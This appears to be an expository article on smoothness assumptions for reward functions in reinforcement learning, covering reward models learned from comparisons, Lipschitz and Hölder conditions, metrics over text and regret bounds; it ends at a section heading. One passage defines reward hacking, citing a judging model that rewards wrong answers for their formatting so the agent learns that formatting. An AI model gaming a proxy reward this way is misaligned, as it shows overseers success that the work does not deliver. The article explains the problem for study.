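# Smoothness assumptions on reward functions in reinforcement learning

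## Rewards, reward models and how agents learn from them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a high score. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation and action. Under a smoothness assumption, this rule gives similar numbers to similar cases, such as two nearly identical positions of a robot arm or two nearly identical answers to one question. The assumption matters because no agent tries every case. If similar cases have similar scores, a few thousand scored examples carry information about the millions of cases that the agent has never met. Otherwise, each example carries little information about any other case.

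Much of the theory assumes some form of smoothness. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, assume a smooth reward when they work out how much a system loses by acting on a reward that a neural network has inferred from human judgments. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume a smooth reward to argue that a learned reward with very sharp peaks must be wrong somewhere. But many rewards in everyday engineering use are not smooth. For example, when the reward depends on whether a computer program passes its tests, changing one character can change the result.

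### States, actions and long-term value

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor.

A cart on a straight track is a simple example that has all five. The state is the cart's position x, and the two actions are a push to the left and a push to the right. The transition function is deterministic, and each push moves the cart by 0.1 in the direction of the push. The reward is 1 if x is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state, and it may involve chance, as in "push right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1".

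The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. The agent tries to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts for 0.81. Discounting also keeps the total finite. With the same γ, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

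The value function is this expected discounted sum, and it has two forms. V(s) is the sum expected when the agent follows a given policy from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the sum expected when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes prediction, which is estimating these values for a fixed policy, from control, which is finding the best policy.

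The cart shows the difference between reward and value. Suppose the policy is "always push right", γ is 0.9, and the run ends when the cart earns its first 1. Starting from x = 0.8, the cart earns 0 at 0.8, 0 at 0.9 and 1 at 1.0, so V(0.8) = 0.9² = 0.81. If the cart first takes one step to the left, it earns the 1 two steps later, so Q(0.8, left) = 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The rewards at 0.7 and 0.9 are both 0, so immediate rewards give the agent no reason to prefer either direction, but the Q-values favor moving right. Most algorithms therefore focus on estimating values, one step at a time, with the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the reward there plus γ times the expected value of the next state. At x = 0.8, this gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

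Language models fit the same scheme in a simpler form. Ackermann and colleagues follow common practice in treating the prompt as the state and the whole reply as a single action that ends the episode. There are no later rewards to discount, so Q equals the reward for that reply.

All of this assumes that one number can express the agent's purpose. This assumption is called the reward hypothesis, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of the dogmas. Rawat remarks that engineers in the control tradition typically take the objective as given and ask only whether they can compute a good policy for it. That habit is unhelpful for questions about smoothness, because whether a reward is smooth depends a great deal on where it came from.

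### Rewards written by hand and rewards computed by a check

The oldest method is for a person to write the reward formula. Yu and colleagues give the example of a simulated walking robot whose reward combines bonuses for staying upright and moving forward with a penalty for effort. Rewards computed this way tend to change gradually. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses eight simulated robotics tasks and describes their built-in rewards as simple functions of distances, positions and velocities.

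Hand-written rewards can also contain a step, and some combine a step with a term that varies gradually. In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, a standard practice task, a car starts near the bottom of a valley, at a position between −0.6 and −0.4. At each time step it receives a penalty of 0.1 times the square of the action, which is the force it applies. It receives a reward of 100 only when it reaches the hilltop at position 0.45. Until that first happens, the data contain only penalties for pushing, so the best policy on those data is not to push.

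Yu and colleagues call a reward given only at the goal "extremely sparse" and describe a common alternative, which is to reward the agent by how close it is to the goal. Applied carelessly to the cart, this alternative changes the task. The designer wants the cart to reach at least x = 1, but a reward of minus the distance to x = 1 is highest at exactly that point. It gives −0.2 at both 0.8 and 1.2, where the original reward gives 0 and 1 respectively.

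A second source of reward is a program that checks the result. Rewards of this kind are called verifiable rewards. The simplest ones only check for a match. In *StructVRM* (2025), a system for training models on problems with images and text, the reward for a multiple-choice question is 1 if the model's answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Checks are often slightly more elaborate. Ackermann and colleagues describe rewards for mathematics that add a term for a correct answer to a term for putting it in the required format, which lets the program find the answer among the working.

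*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, recommends such checks wherever the task allows them. A check returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, and flattery does not raise the score. However, somebody must be able to specify the check, and for open-ended helpfulness mostly nobody can. Checks also still involve human influence, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) locates in the reference answer or test suite that comes with each task.

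An exact-match check has the same shape as the cart's reward. If the right answer is 42, both 41 and a blank page earn 0, so the score doesn't reflect how close an answer was.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

For many tasks, nobody can write a formula or a check for success. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot scrambling an egg. It is unclear what function of the robot's sensors would measure success, though a person can easily recognize it. So they trained a neural network to predict the reward from human choices. The agent acts, and a person watches two clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The network adjusts its scores to fit the choices so far, the agent trains on those scores, and the person receives new clips to compare. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to judge a pair, and the agents received human feedback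 on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. Such a network is called a reward model, and most work on language models now builds one the same way, using two replies to the same prompt instead of two clips.

Getting numbers out of choices requires a theory of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the modern form from the original. Give each item a positive strength p, and suppose that a judge prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as the exponential of a score r, divide top and bottom by the strength of A, and the result is

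P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37 and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives more than 99%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins.

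The cart's reward is exactly 1 higher at x = 1.2 than at x = 0.8. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model would pick 1.2 about 73 times in 100 and 0.8 the other 27. A learner can recover the gap from these frequencies by taking the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1. A single choice is noisy and doesn't show how large the gap is.

In practice, a reward model for text is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and reply into one number. Training minimizes the average of −log P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply) over the collected pairs. If the model scores the chosen reply 1 higher than the rejected reply, the loss for that pair is 0.31. If it scores the chosen reply 1 lower, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the chosen reply's score relative to the rejected reply's.

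The formula contains only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no probability, and comparisons cannot fix the overall level. When judges compare only replies to the same prompt, the level can also differ from one prompt to the next. Luo and colleagues fix it by convention, requiring the rewards of all possible replies to a prompt to sum to zero. How smoothly a learned reward varies between prompts therefore depends partly on a convention or on the network, rather than on the comparisons.

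The unit of reward depends on the model of how people choose, too. Luo and colleagues also cover the Thurstone model, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution. Under that model, a reward difference of 1 gives an 84% chance of choosing the higher-reward option, instead of 73%. Christiano and colleagues kept the logistic curve but assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. This lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps the probability at 95%, however large the difference.

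A harder objection is that there may be no single number to recover. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's text, people's preferences drift during labelling, depend on how a question is framed, and can form a cycle on complex material, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle, so a reward model fitted to this data is a compromise, and its shape reflects that compromise as well as the judges' preferences.

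The Bradley–Terry curve is a smooth function of the difference in reward, but it doesn't limit how fast the reward changes from one case to the next. Suppose a judge compares the cart at 0.8 with a second cart that slides slowly to the right. The judge picks the second cart half the time until it reaches x = 1, and 73% of the time after that. The step in the reward causes a step in how often the judge picks the second cart, so a learner that needs a smooth reward has to assume smoothness separately.

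### True rewards, proxy rewards and the gap between two samples

The true reward scores what the designers want, and the proxy reward is what training uses in its place. Ackermann and colleagues count reward models, rule-based checks and judging models (language models prompted to grade answers) as proxies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that a learned proxy is used in the hope that the best policy under the proxy reward is also the best under the true reward.

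Reward hacking happens when training raises the proxy reward without raising the true reward. Ackermann and colleagues give the example of a judging model that gives a wrong answer a high score because of its formatting, so the agent learns to produce that formatting.

The quality of a learned proxy depends on how it fills in the cases between its examples. The cart is useful again here because the right answer is easy to see. Suppose a learner doesn't know the rule, but has seen that x = 0.8 earned 0 and x = 1.2 earned 1. What reward should it predict for x = 0.95?

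Without assumptions, a learner has no basis for predicting any particular reward between the two samples, since any number is consistent with them. A learner that assumes gradual change might draw a straight line between the samples and predict 0.375. A learner that copies the nearest sample, the one at 0.8, would correctly predict 0. This success is luck, because the two samples happen to be equally far from the threshold. If the second sample had been at 1.4, the same method would have predicted 0 at x = 1.05, where the reward is 1.

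A learner might instead know that the reward is a single step at an unknown place. If every place between 0.8 and 1.2 is equally likely, the chance that the step lies at or below 0.95 is 0.15/0.4, which is again 0.375. The straight line therefore gives a sensible average over the possible locations of the step, although no position on the track has a reward of 0.375. The two learners differ once they can take more samples. The one that expects a step can test the midpoint of the remaining gap each time, which locates the threshold to within 0.0004 after ten more trials. It doesn't need smoothness, because it knows there is a single step and positions on a track come in order. Replies to a prompt have no such order, so a learner that has scores for two of them must first decide what it would mean for a third to be close to either.

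## What it means for a reward to be smooth

Every definition of smoothness compares the distance between two cases with the numerical difference between their rewards. The distance comes from a metric, a function dist(x, y) that is zero when x and y are the same case and positive otherwise. A metric also satisfies dist(x, y) = dist(y, x), and going through a third case never makes the distance shorter. The cart's track is the easiest place to start because it has an obvious metric, the difference in position |x − y|.

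### From continuous to Lipschitz

Continuity is the weakest condition. A reward r is continuous at x if for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that

|r(x) − r(y)| < ε whenever dist(x, y) < δ.

A reward equal to minus the distance to x = 1 is continuous everywhere, but the cart's original reward has a jump at x = 1, so it is not continuous there. With a tolerance of 0.5, no δ works, because positions just left of 1 earn 0 and position 1 earns 1.

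Continuity is little help in predicting the reward at a new point, because it guarantees that a suitable δ exists but not how large it is. If a continuous reward is 0 at x = 0.8 and 1 at x = 1.2, it can still have any value at x = 0.95.

The Hölder condition adds a rate. A reward is Hölder of order β, for β above 0 and at most 1, if there is a constant C such that

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ C · dist(x, y)^β for all x and y.

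The reward r(x) = √x, for x ≥ 0, has order 1/2 with C = 1. A sample at a distance of 0.04 determines the reward to within 0.2, and one at a distance of 0.01 determines it to within 0.1, so halving the error requires a sample four times as close.

With β = 1 the condition becomes |r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L · dist(x, y), and a function that satisfies it is Lipschitz. Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces*, define the Lipschitz constant as

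L = sup |r(x) − r(y)| / dist(x, y),

where "sup" means the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds for any pair of points. Minus the distance to x = 1 has L = 1. The square root has no finite L, because the ratio between 0 and a nearby point h is √h/h = 1/√h. This is 10 at h = 0.01 and 100 at h = 0.0001. The whole problem lies at 0: from x = 0.25 onwards, the square root is Lipschitz with L = 1.

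If L is known, each sample limits the reward at every other point. For any sampled point x′, the reward at x is at least r(x′) − L · dist(x, x′) and at most r(x′) + L · dist(x, x′). The two cart samples, 0 at 0.8 and 1 at 1.2, require L to be at least 1/0.4 = 2.5. If L is exactly 2.5, the reward at 0.95 must be 0.375, which is the straight-line prediction. If L is 5, the reward at 0.95 lies between −0.25 and 0.75. If L is 10, it lies between −1.5 and 1.5, which adds no information if the reward is already known to lie between 0 and 1.

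Ackermann and colleagues use the same inequality to argue that a proxy reward with very sharp peaks must be wrong somewhere. Suppose the true reward has L = 2 and two actions are 0.1 apart. Their true rewards differ by at most 0.2, so if their proxy rewards differ by 1, the proxy is wrong by at least 0.4 on one of them.

### Smooth gradients and smooth pieces

Minus the distance to x = 1 is Lipschitz but has a corner: its slope switches from +1 to −1 at x = 1. A stronger condition rules corners out. The reward must have a gradient ∇r (its slope in each direction), and the gradient must itself be Lipschitz:

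‖∇r(x) − ∇r(y)‖ ≤ M · dist(x, y).

Minus the squared distance, −(x − 1)², satisfies this condition with M = 2. The condition allows better predictions near a sample. If a learner knows the reward and the slope at one point and extrapolates in a straight line, the error at distance h is at most Mh²/2, which is 0.01 for M = 2 and h = 0.1. Papers on optimization often use "smooth" only for this condition. Ackermann and colleagues use the word this way when they assume a smooth proxy reward, but they assume only that the true reward is Lipschitz.

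Hölder orders above 1 describe still smoother rewards. An exponent above 1 in the original formula would force the reward to be constant on the track, because cutting any journey into many tiny steps would make the total permitted change arbitrarily small. Order 1.5 therefore means that the slope exists and is Hölder of order 0.5, and order 2 means that the slope is Lipschitz. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning in Smooth MDPs* (Maran, Metelli and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar range of conditions, in which the reward has ν derivatives and all of them are Lipschitz. The case ν = 0 is the plain Lipschitz condition, and the smoothest rewards have derivatives of every order, as polynomials and exponentials do.

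Maran and colleagues consider smoothness a fair assumption about rewards, since people usually design them and will probably choose infinitely differentiable functions most of the time. Gottesman and colleagues expect the opposite in navigation and robotics, where the reward typically comes from reaching a set of goal states and is therefore discontinuous. Both descriptions fit real tasks, and the reward in *Mountain Car Continuous* has a smooth part and a discontinuous part.

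Piecewise smoothness covers such mixtures. The cases divide into a finite number of regions R₁, …, Rₙ, and the reward follows a different smooth function in each one:

r(x) = rᵢ(x) for x in Rᵢ, with every rᵢ Lipschitz.

The reward can jump only at the borders between regions. The cart's reward is constant in each of its two regions, x < 1 and x ≥ 1. Within a region, samples are as informative as for any Lipschitz reward, but a learner has to find the borders.

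### Steep regions and jumps

A small change to the cart's reward removes the jump. Replace the step by a logistic curve of sharpness k:

r(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − 1))).

The slope of this curve is k · r(x) · (1 − r(x)), which is greatest at x = 1, where r(x) = 1/2. The Lipschitz constant is this maximum slope, k/4.

A general rule gives the same answer. Asadi (2020), in *Smoothness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Action Spaces*, proves that when one Lipschitz function feeds into another, the constant of the combination is at most the product of their constants. Here the inner function k(x − 1) has constant k and the plain logistic function has constant 1/4, so the product is k/4. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) uses the same 1/4 to bound how fast the expected reward changes in a model of digital treatment. Asadi also applies the product rule to neural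 networks. Common layers are Lipschitz, so a network made of them is Lipschitz too, but the bound can be very large. Ten layers with a constant of 3 each give a bound of 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

With k = 1,000, the logistic reward has L = 250. It differs from the step by less than 0.0001 at every position more than 0.01 from the threshold. On a track from 0 to 2, 1% of positions are closer than that, so 100 samples at random positions have a 37% chance of missing them all. If they do, both rewards give the learner nearly the same data.

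The steep curve has a finite L and the other reward has none, so in theory they belong to different classes. In practice, an L of 250 is of little use. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a sample limits the reward only at points closer than 1/L, which is 0.004 here. Sampling the whole track at that spacing takes about 250 samples, compared with three when L is 2.5. A proof that only requires L to be finite applies to the steep curve, but its guarantee may be too weak to use.

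### The coarse-grained slope

Gottesman and colleagues propose a measure that gives the step and the steep curve nearly the same number. They choose a length scale ℓ and ignore all pairs of points closer than ℓ:

L_ℓ = sup |f(x) − f(y)| / dist(x, y), over pairs with dist(x, y) ≥ ℓ.

This is the coarse-grained slope. They define it for Q-functions, after finding that long-term values change in steps in a simulated swimming task, but the formula applies to any function, including a reward. The slope is finite for every bounded function and approaches the ordinary Lipschitz constant as ℓ shrinks to zero.

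A unit step has a coarse-grained slope of L_ℓ = 1/ℓ, because its values differ by at most 1 and the points being compared are at least ℓ apart. This slope is 10 at ℓ = 0.1 and 100 at ℓ = 0.01. The logistic curve with k = 1,000 also has an L_ℓ of almost exactly 10 at ℓ = 0.1, although its true L is 250.

Gottesman and colleagues work out L_ℓ for a staircase with steps 0.1 high and 0.1 wide, for which L is infinite. Two points barely more than 0.1 apart can have two steps between them, a rise of 0.2, so L_ℓ is 2 at ℓ = 0.1. The extra step matters less over longer distances, so L_ℓ falls to 1.1 at ℓ = 1 and approaches 1, the overall slope of the stairs, as ℓ grows.

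This measure gives a loose error limit close to the samples. At distances up to ℓ, Gottesman and colleagues derive a limit of L_ℓ · (distance + 2ℓ), which doesn't shrink to zero as the distance does. With ℓ = 0.1, it allows an error of 0.4 right beside a sample on the staircase, which is four times the height of a step. At a distance of 1, with ℓ = 1, the measure allows an error of 1.1, close to the actual rise of 1. The coarse-grained slope is useful when many small jumps add up to a trend. It doesn't help with the cart's single step, where it equals 1/ℓ, because any reward between 0 and 1 has a coarse-grained slope of at most 1/ℓ, so the value adds no information beyond the range.

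L_ℓ is, however, easier to bound from samples than L. Any pair of samples gives a lower limit on L, as the cart's samples gave 2.5, but no number of samples gives an upper limit, because a steeper stretch could lie between two of them. Gottesman and colleagues prove that samples can give an upper limit on L_ℓ if they are dense enough and something else limits how much the function changes between neighboring points.

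### Sparse, noisy and binary rewards

People often mention jumps together with three other difficulties. A sparse reward is constant almost everywhere, a noisy reward varies when the agent repeats an action in the same state, and a binary reward takes only two values. These rewards for a cart on a track from 0 to 2 show that each can occur without the others.

| Reward | Jumps | Sparse | Noisy | Binary |
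| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x below 1, and x + 1 from 1 onwards | yes | no | no | no |
| 0, except for a ramp up to 1 and back down within 0.05 of x = 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| minus the distance to x = 1, plus a random error | no | no | yes | no |
| 0 anywhere on this track, 1 anywhere on a second track 2 units away | no | no | no | yes |

The ramp is Lipschitz with L = 20, so an agent that lands on it can follow it to the top. Landing on it is difficult because the reward is 0 on the other 95% of the track, so the agent can't tell from the reward which way to move.

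A noisy reward counts as smooth if its average is smooth. Maran and colleagues write the received reward as the reward function plus an independent random term, and they impose smoothness only on the function. Averaging repeated readings distinguishes noise from a jump in the function. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 100 readings at one position has a standard deviation of 0.05. At a jump, the averages on either side still differ by the full size of the jump, however many readings the agent takes.

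Binary rewards come closest to implying a jump. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) proves that if the state space is connected and the actions are discrete, a continuous policy that always picks a single action must pick the same one everywhere. By the same argument, a two-valued reward on an unbroken track is either constant or has a jump. The binary reward in the table avoids a jump only because there is empty space between the tracks, which gives the reward a Lipschitz constant of 1/2.

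Binary rewards can still come from a smooth reward function. If the cart receives a reward of 1 with a probability that rises gradually along the track, and 0 otherwise, the expected reward has no jump.

### Which cases count as close

Measuring the track in centimeters instead of meters divides the Lipschitz constant L by 100 without changing the task. L therefore means little without a specified metric, and some metrics make the Lipschitz condition trivial to satisfy.

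Every reward function on a finite set is Lipschitz, because the largest difference between rewards divided by the smallest distance between different points is a finite upper bound on L. Replies of up to 1,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model handles) form a very large but finite set. If every two different replies are at distance 1, any reward between 0 and 1 has L of at most 1. But observing one reply's reward then shows only that every other reply's reward is within 1 of it, which already follows from the range of the rewards.

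Le Lan and colleagues call this all-or-nothing distance the identity metric and show that it makes every bounded function Lipschitz. At the opposite extreme, their trivial metric puts all states at distance 0 (which strictly makes it a pseudo-metric), so only constant functions are continuous. A useful metric has to lie between the two, placing some states close enough that the reward at one is informative about the reward at another, and others far enough apart that their rewards can differ.

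Gottesman and colleagues give the example of a maze, where two points on opposite sides of a wall may be very close in a straight line but many steps apart for the agent. Suppose the reward is minus the number of meters left to walk to the exit, and two points 0.2 meters apart across a wall have 2 and 12 meters to go. If distance is measured in a straight line, L is at least 10/0.2 = 50. If it is measured along the shortest walk, L is 1, because walking one meter changes the remaining distance by at most one meter. But a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere still jumps under this distance, just as the cart's reward does on a track without walls.

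For text, a simple candidate is edit distance, the number of words you must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. "The drug is safe for children" becomes "The drug is not safe for children" with one edit. If the first sentence is true and has a reward of 1, and the second is false and has a reward of −1, L must be at least 2 per edit. The bound then allows a single edit to move the reward across its full range, from −1 to 1, so knowing the reward of one reply doesn't narrow down the reward of any other. Edit distance can also be large between texts with much the same meaning. "Children can take this medicine without risk" is seven edits away from the first sentence.

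The main alternative is to measure the distance between the texts' embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent texts internally. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) takes this approach. It assumes that the scores behind a model's next-word predictions are Lipschitz in the embedding, up to a small error, and proves that texts with close embeddings then have similar next-word probabilities. It also shows that the embedding is a Lipschitz function of the numbers that represent the input words for several types of model, including transformers (the usual design of language models) with inputs of limited size. Neither result concerns rewards or guarantees that the embeddings of "safe" and "not safe" are far apart. If they are close together, the reward is as steep in embedding distance as in edit distance.

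Ackermann and colleagues admit that the distance their argument relies on is hard to define for language models. They suggest using a representation that captures closeness in meaning, such as the hidden space of the model being trained. Distances in that space would change as the model trains.

*Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) instead compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the next token. It assumes that a small shift in these probabilities causes only a small change in the value of the continuation. To check this, the researchers slightly disturbed the embeddings of 100 prompts from mathematics, programming and science benchmarks, and the values changed slowly. But the reward was the model's own likelihood for the text, which is computed from those same probabilities, so the result is little evidence that other rewards are smooth. The paper warns that the assumption may fail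 for discontinuous rewards.

Smoothness can also describe how scores change within a single reply. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a smooth reward model gives similar scores at neighboring tokens of a reply, unless a token adds substantial information. Distance here is measured between positions in the text, so this property doesn't limit how much the scores of two separate replies can differ.

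### Can a metric make any reward smooth?

If the metric is a free choice, it seems easy to make any reward smooth by defining the distance between two cases as the difference between their rewards, dist(x, y) = |r(x) − r(y)|. Every reward then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Under this distance, all cart positions below 1 coincide, all positions from 1 onwards coincide, and the two groups are 1 apart, so the reward no longer jumps between them.

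Le Lan and colleagues study smoothness in long-term values. One of their metrics sets the distance between two states to the largest difference, over all actions, between their optimal Q-values, so the optimal Q-function has a Lipschitz constant of 1 by construction. They tested several metrics on 100 randomly generated decision processes, each with 200 states and 5 actions. In each test, they treated the optimal Q-values of some states as known and predicted each remaining state's values from the nearest known state. The metric built from Q-values did particularly well, while metrics that only separated equivalent states from all others did poorly.

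However, computing that metric requires the Q-values that the learner is trying to find. Similarly, in the cart example, a learner must already know the reward at 0.95 to decide whether 0.95 is close to 0.8 or to 1.2 under the reward-based distance. A bisimulation metric, which compares states by their immediate rewards and by where their actions lead, also gives the optimal Q-function a constant of 1. But computing it requires a full model of the environment, including the rewards, and the amount of computation grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of states.

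The objection establishes that a suitable metric always exists, but a learner can use one only if it is available before the rewards are. Theoretical work generally assumes that the metric is given. *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* (2026) starts from state and action spaces that already have metrics and calls its Lipschitz assumption fundamental to the analysis. *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* (2011) points out that earlier algorithms for bandit problems also depend on a given metric. In these problems, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, with no changing state. One of the algorithms needs a fixed and known metric under which the reward has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and another needs to know a similar pseudo-metric.

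A designer can use prior knowledge to define part of a metric. If the designer knows that the cart's finish line is at x = 1, they can add 1 to the distance between any two positions on opposite sides of it. The cart's reward then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and nearby positions on the same side still count as close. This requires knowing where the finish line is, not only that it exists.

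Even with a good metric, the agent may not know the Hölder order. Hadiji (2019), in *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits*, studies this problem for bandits with a continuous range of actions. Natural strategies bound the agent's total loss when it knows the order and the constant, but without that knowledge no algorithm can match those bounds across all orders. *Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits* (2019) proves a similar impossibility for agents that see some information about the situation before each choice, and *Smooth Bandit Optimization* (2020) looks for strategies that limit the harm from not knowing the order when it may be above 1. In many statistical problems, not knowing the smoothness increases the error by at most a logarithmic factor, but Hadiji shows that in these bandit problems the increase is polynomial.

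## Why theory assumes that rewards are smooth

Theorists usually justify assuming smooth rewards as follows. On a continuous space, no finite number of samples can determine an arbitrary reward. If the reward is smooth, each sample also gives information about nearby points, which makes learning possible. Theorists then take real rewards to be smooth enough to satisfy the assumption, and conclude that guarantees for smooth rewards apply in practice. The assumption has a long history. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls Lipschitz continuity a key tool of the theory and cites work from 1975 onwards.

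### One rewarded point

Suppose the cart's track runs from 0 to 2, and the reward is 1 at a single position and 0 everywhere else. If every position is equally likely to be the rewarded one, any finite set of samples misses it with probability 1. The agent then sees only zeros, as it would if the reward were 0 everywhere, so no method can tell the two cases apart.

*Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (Krishnamurthy, Langford and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the losses of other actions mislead the agent about where the best action is. The agent repeatedly picks a number a between 0 and 1. Its loss is 1/4 + 1.5 · |a − 1/2|, except at one secret number, where the loss is 1/10. The losses it observes lead it to a = 1/2, where the loss is 0.25. Its loss is at least 0.15 above the minimum in every round, so the excess is at least 150 over 1,000 rounds.

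This shortfall, added up over K rounds or episodes, is called the regret:

R_K = Σ (V*(s_k) − V_k(s_k)), summed over k = 1, …, K.

Here s_k is the starting state of episode k, V* is the value of the best policy, and V_k is the value of the policy the agent used in that episode. Theorists call a problem learnable if some algorithm's regret grows more slowly than K, so the average regret per episode shrinks to zero. In the secret number problem, the average regret never falls below 0.15. Maran and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning in continuous spaces is not learnable without further assumptions. To illustrate this, they suggest picturing a search for the maximum of a noisy reward with infinitely many jumps.

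The difficulty remains even when the rewarded region is larger than a single point. Suppose an agent searches a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and earns a reward only in one cell with sides of length 0.01. Testing the cells one after another takes about 50 tests on average if d = 1, and about 5 × 10¹⁹ if d = 10.

These examples show that learning requires some assumption, but not that the assumption has to be smoothness. For the cart, knowing that the reward is a single step was enough.

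### What it costs to learn a Lipschitz reward

The Lipschitz condition solves the problem by limiting the height of narrow peaks. With L = 1, a peak that rises from zero and returns to zero within a distance w of its center can be at most w high, so an agent that misses it loses at most w per episode.

To learn a noiseless reward with Lipschitz constant L everywhere to within ε, an agent can sample a grid fine enough that every point lies within ε/L of a sample. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, this takes about (L/2ε)^d samples. With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, that is 10 samples for d = 1 and ten billion for d = 10. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that counters this exponential growth by dividing the space finely only where the agent goes often and expects high payoffs, but the algorithm still assumes that the optimal Q-function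 is Lipschitz.

Noise adds to the cost, and a short calculation gives the resulting rate. Divide the space into (1/w)^d cells and hide a peak of height w in one of them. Detecting a difference of w in noisy rewards takes about 1/w² visits to a cell, so finding the peak takes about (1/w)^(d+2) episodes. An agent with K episodes therefore can't reliably find a peak of height K^(−1/(d+2)), and it may lose that amount in every episode. Multiplying by K gives a regret of order

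K^((d+1)/(d+2)).

Maran and colleagues report that K^((d+1)/(d+2)) is a lower bound, up to constант factors, on every algorithm's total regret over K episodes in Lipschitz decision processes, where both the rewards and the transition probabilities change gradually. Here d is the combined number of state and action dimensions. Several algorithms achieve the same exponent, so the bound is tight in K. The average regret per episode shrinks as K^(−1/(d+2)), so halving it takes 2^(d+2) times as many episodes, or 8 times as many at d = 1 and 4,096 times as many at d = 10.

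Longer episodes make the problem even harder. In a follow-up, *Local Linearity*, Maran, Papini and colleagues (2024) give a lower bound of 2^H · K^((d+1)/(d+2)), where H is the number of steps per episode. At H = 20, the first factor is about a million. They call Lipschitz processes statistically unfeasible for this reason. *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* avoids the exponential factor by assuming that transitions have a Lipschitz constant below 1, so differences between states shrink at every step.

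### Faster rates for smoother rewards

A learner can exploit additional smoothness by fitting curves to its samples instead of treating the reward as constant near each one. In the first of their two 2024 papers, Maran and colleagues fit polynomials across the whole space. Their *Local Linearity* divides the space into small cells and fits a separate polynomial in each. The error within a cell of width ε is of order ε^β, so a higher Hölder order β allows fewer, larger cells. In the table below, β = 1 is the Lipschitz case, and the last three columns give the exponent of K at d = 10. A lower exponent is better, and an exponent of 1 or more guarantees nothing.

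| Analysis | Exponent of K | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lipschitz lower bound | (d+1)/(d+2) | 0.92 | – | – |
| Polynomials across the whole space | (β+3d/2)/(2β+d) | no guarantee | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Separate polynomials in each cell | (β+2d)/(2β+2d) | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

As β grows, the exponents of both methods approach 1/2, the rate for linear problems in any number of dimensions. The whole-space method has a guarantee only if β exceeds d/2. At d = 10, its exponent is lower than the Lipschitz exponent only if β exceeds 7, so a little extra smoothness doesn't improve the guarantee.

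The cell-by-cell method works for every β and d, but it needs stronger assumptions about the environment. A single Bellman step must turn any bounded function into one with smoothness of order β. Random transitions can smooth future values this much because they average over many possible next states. The immediate reward is not averaged, so it must already have smoothness of order β.

Experiments provide some support for these rates. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) tests an algorithm on a two-dimensional navigation task over 100 episodes of 20 steps and finds lower regret under smoother models. However, the agent knew the reward in advance, so the result concerns smooth movement rather than smooth rewards. Maran and colleagues ran their polynomial method on two small control tasks. The agent learned a good policy with Legendre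 polynomials (a family whose members don't overlap in what they represent) of degree 3, but had made no significant progress after 500 episodes with ordinary polynomials of the same degree. Both sets can represent the same functions, so smoothness alone did not determine whether the agent learned.

### Learning a smooth reward from comparisons

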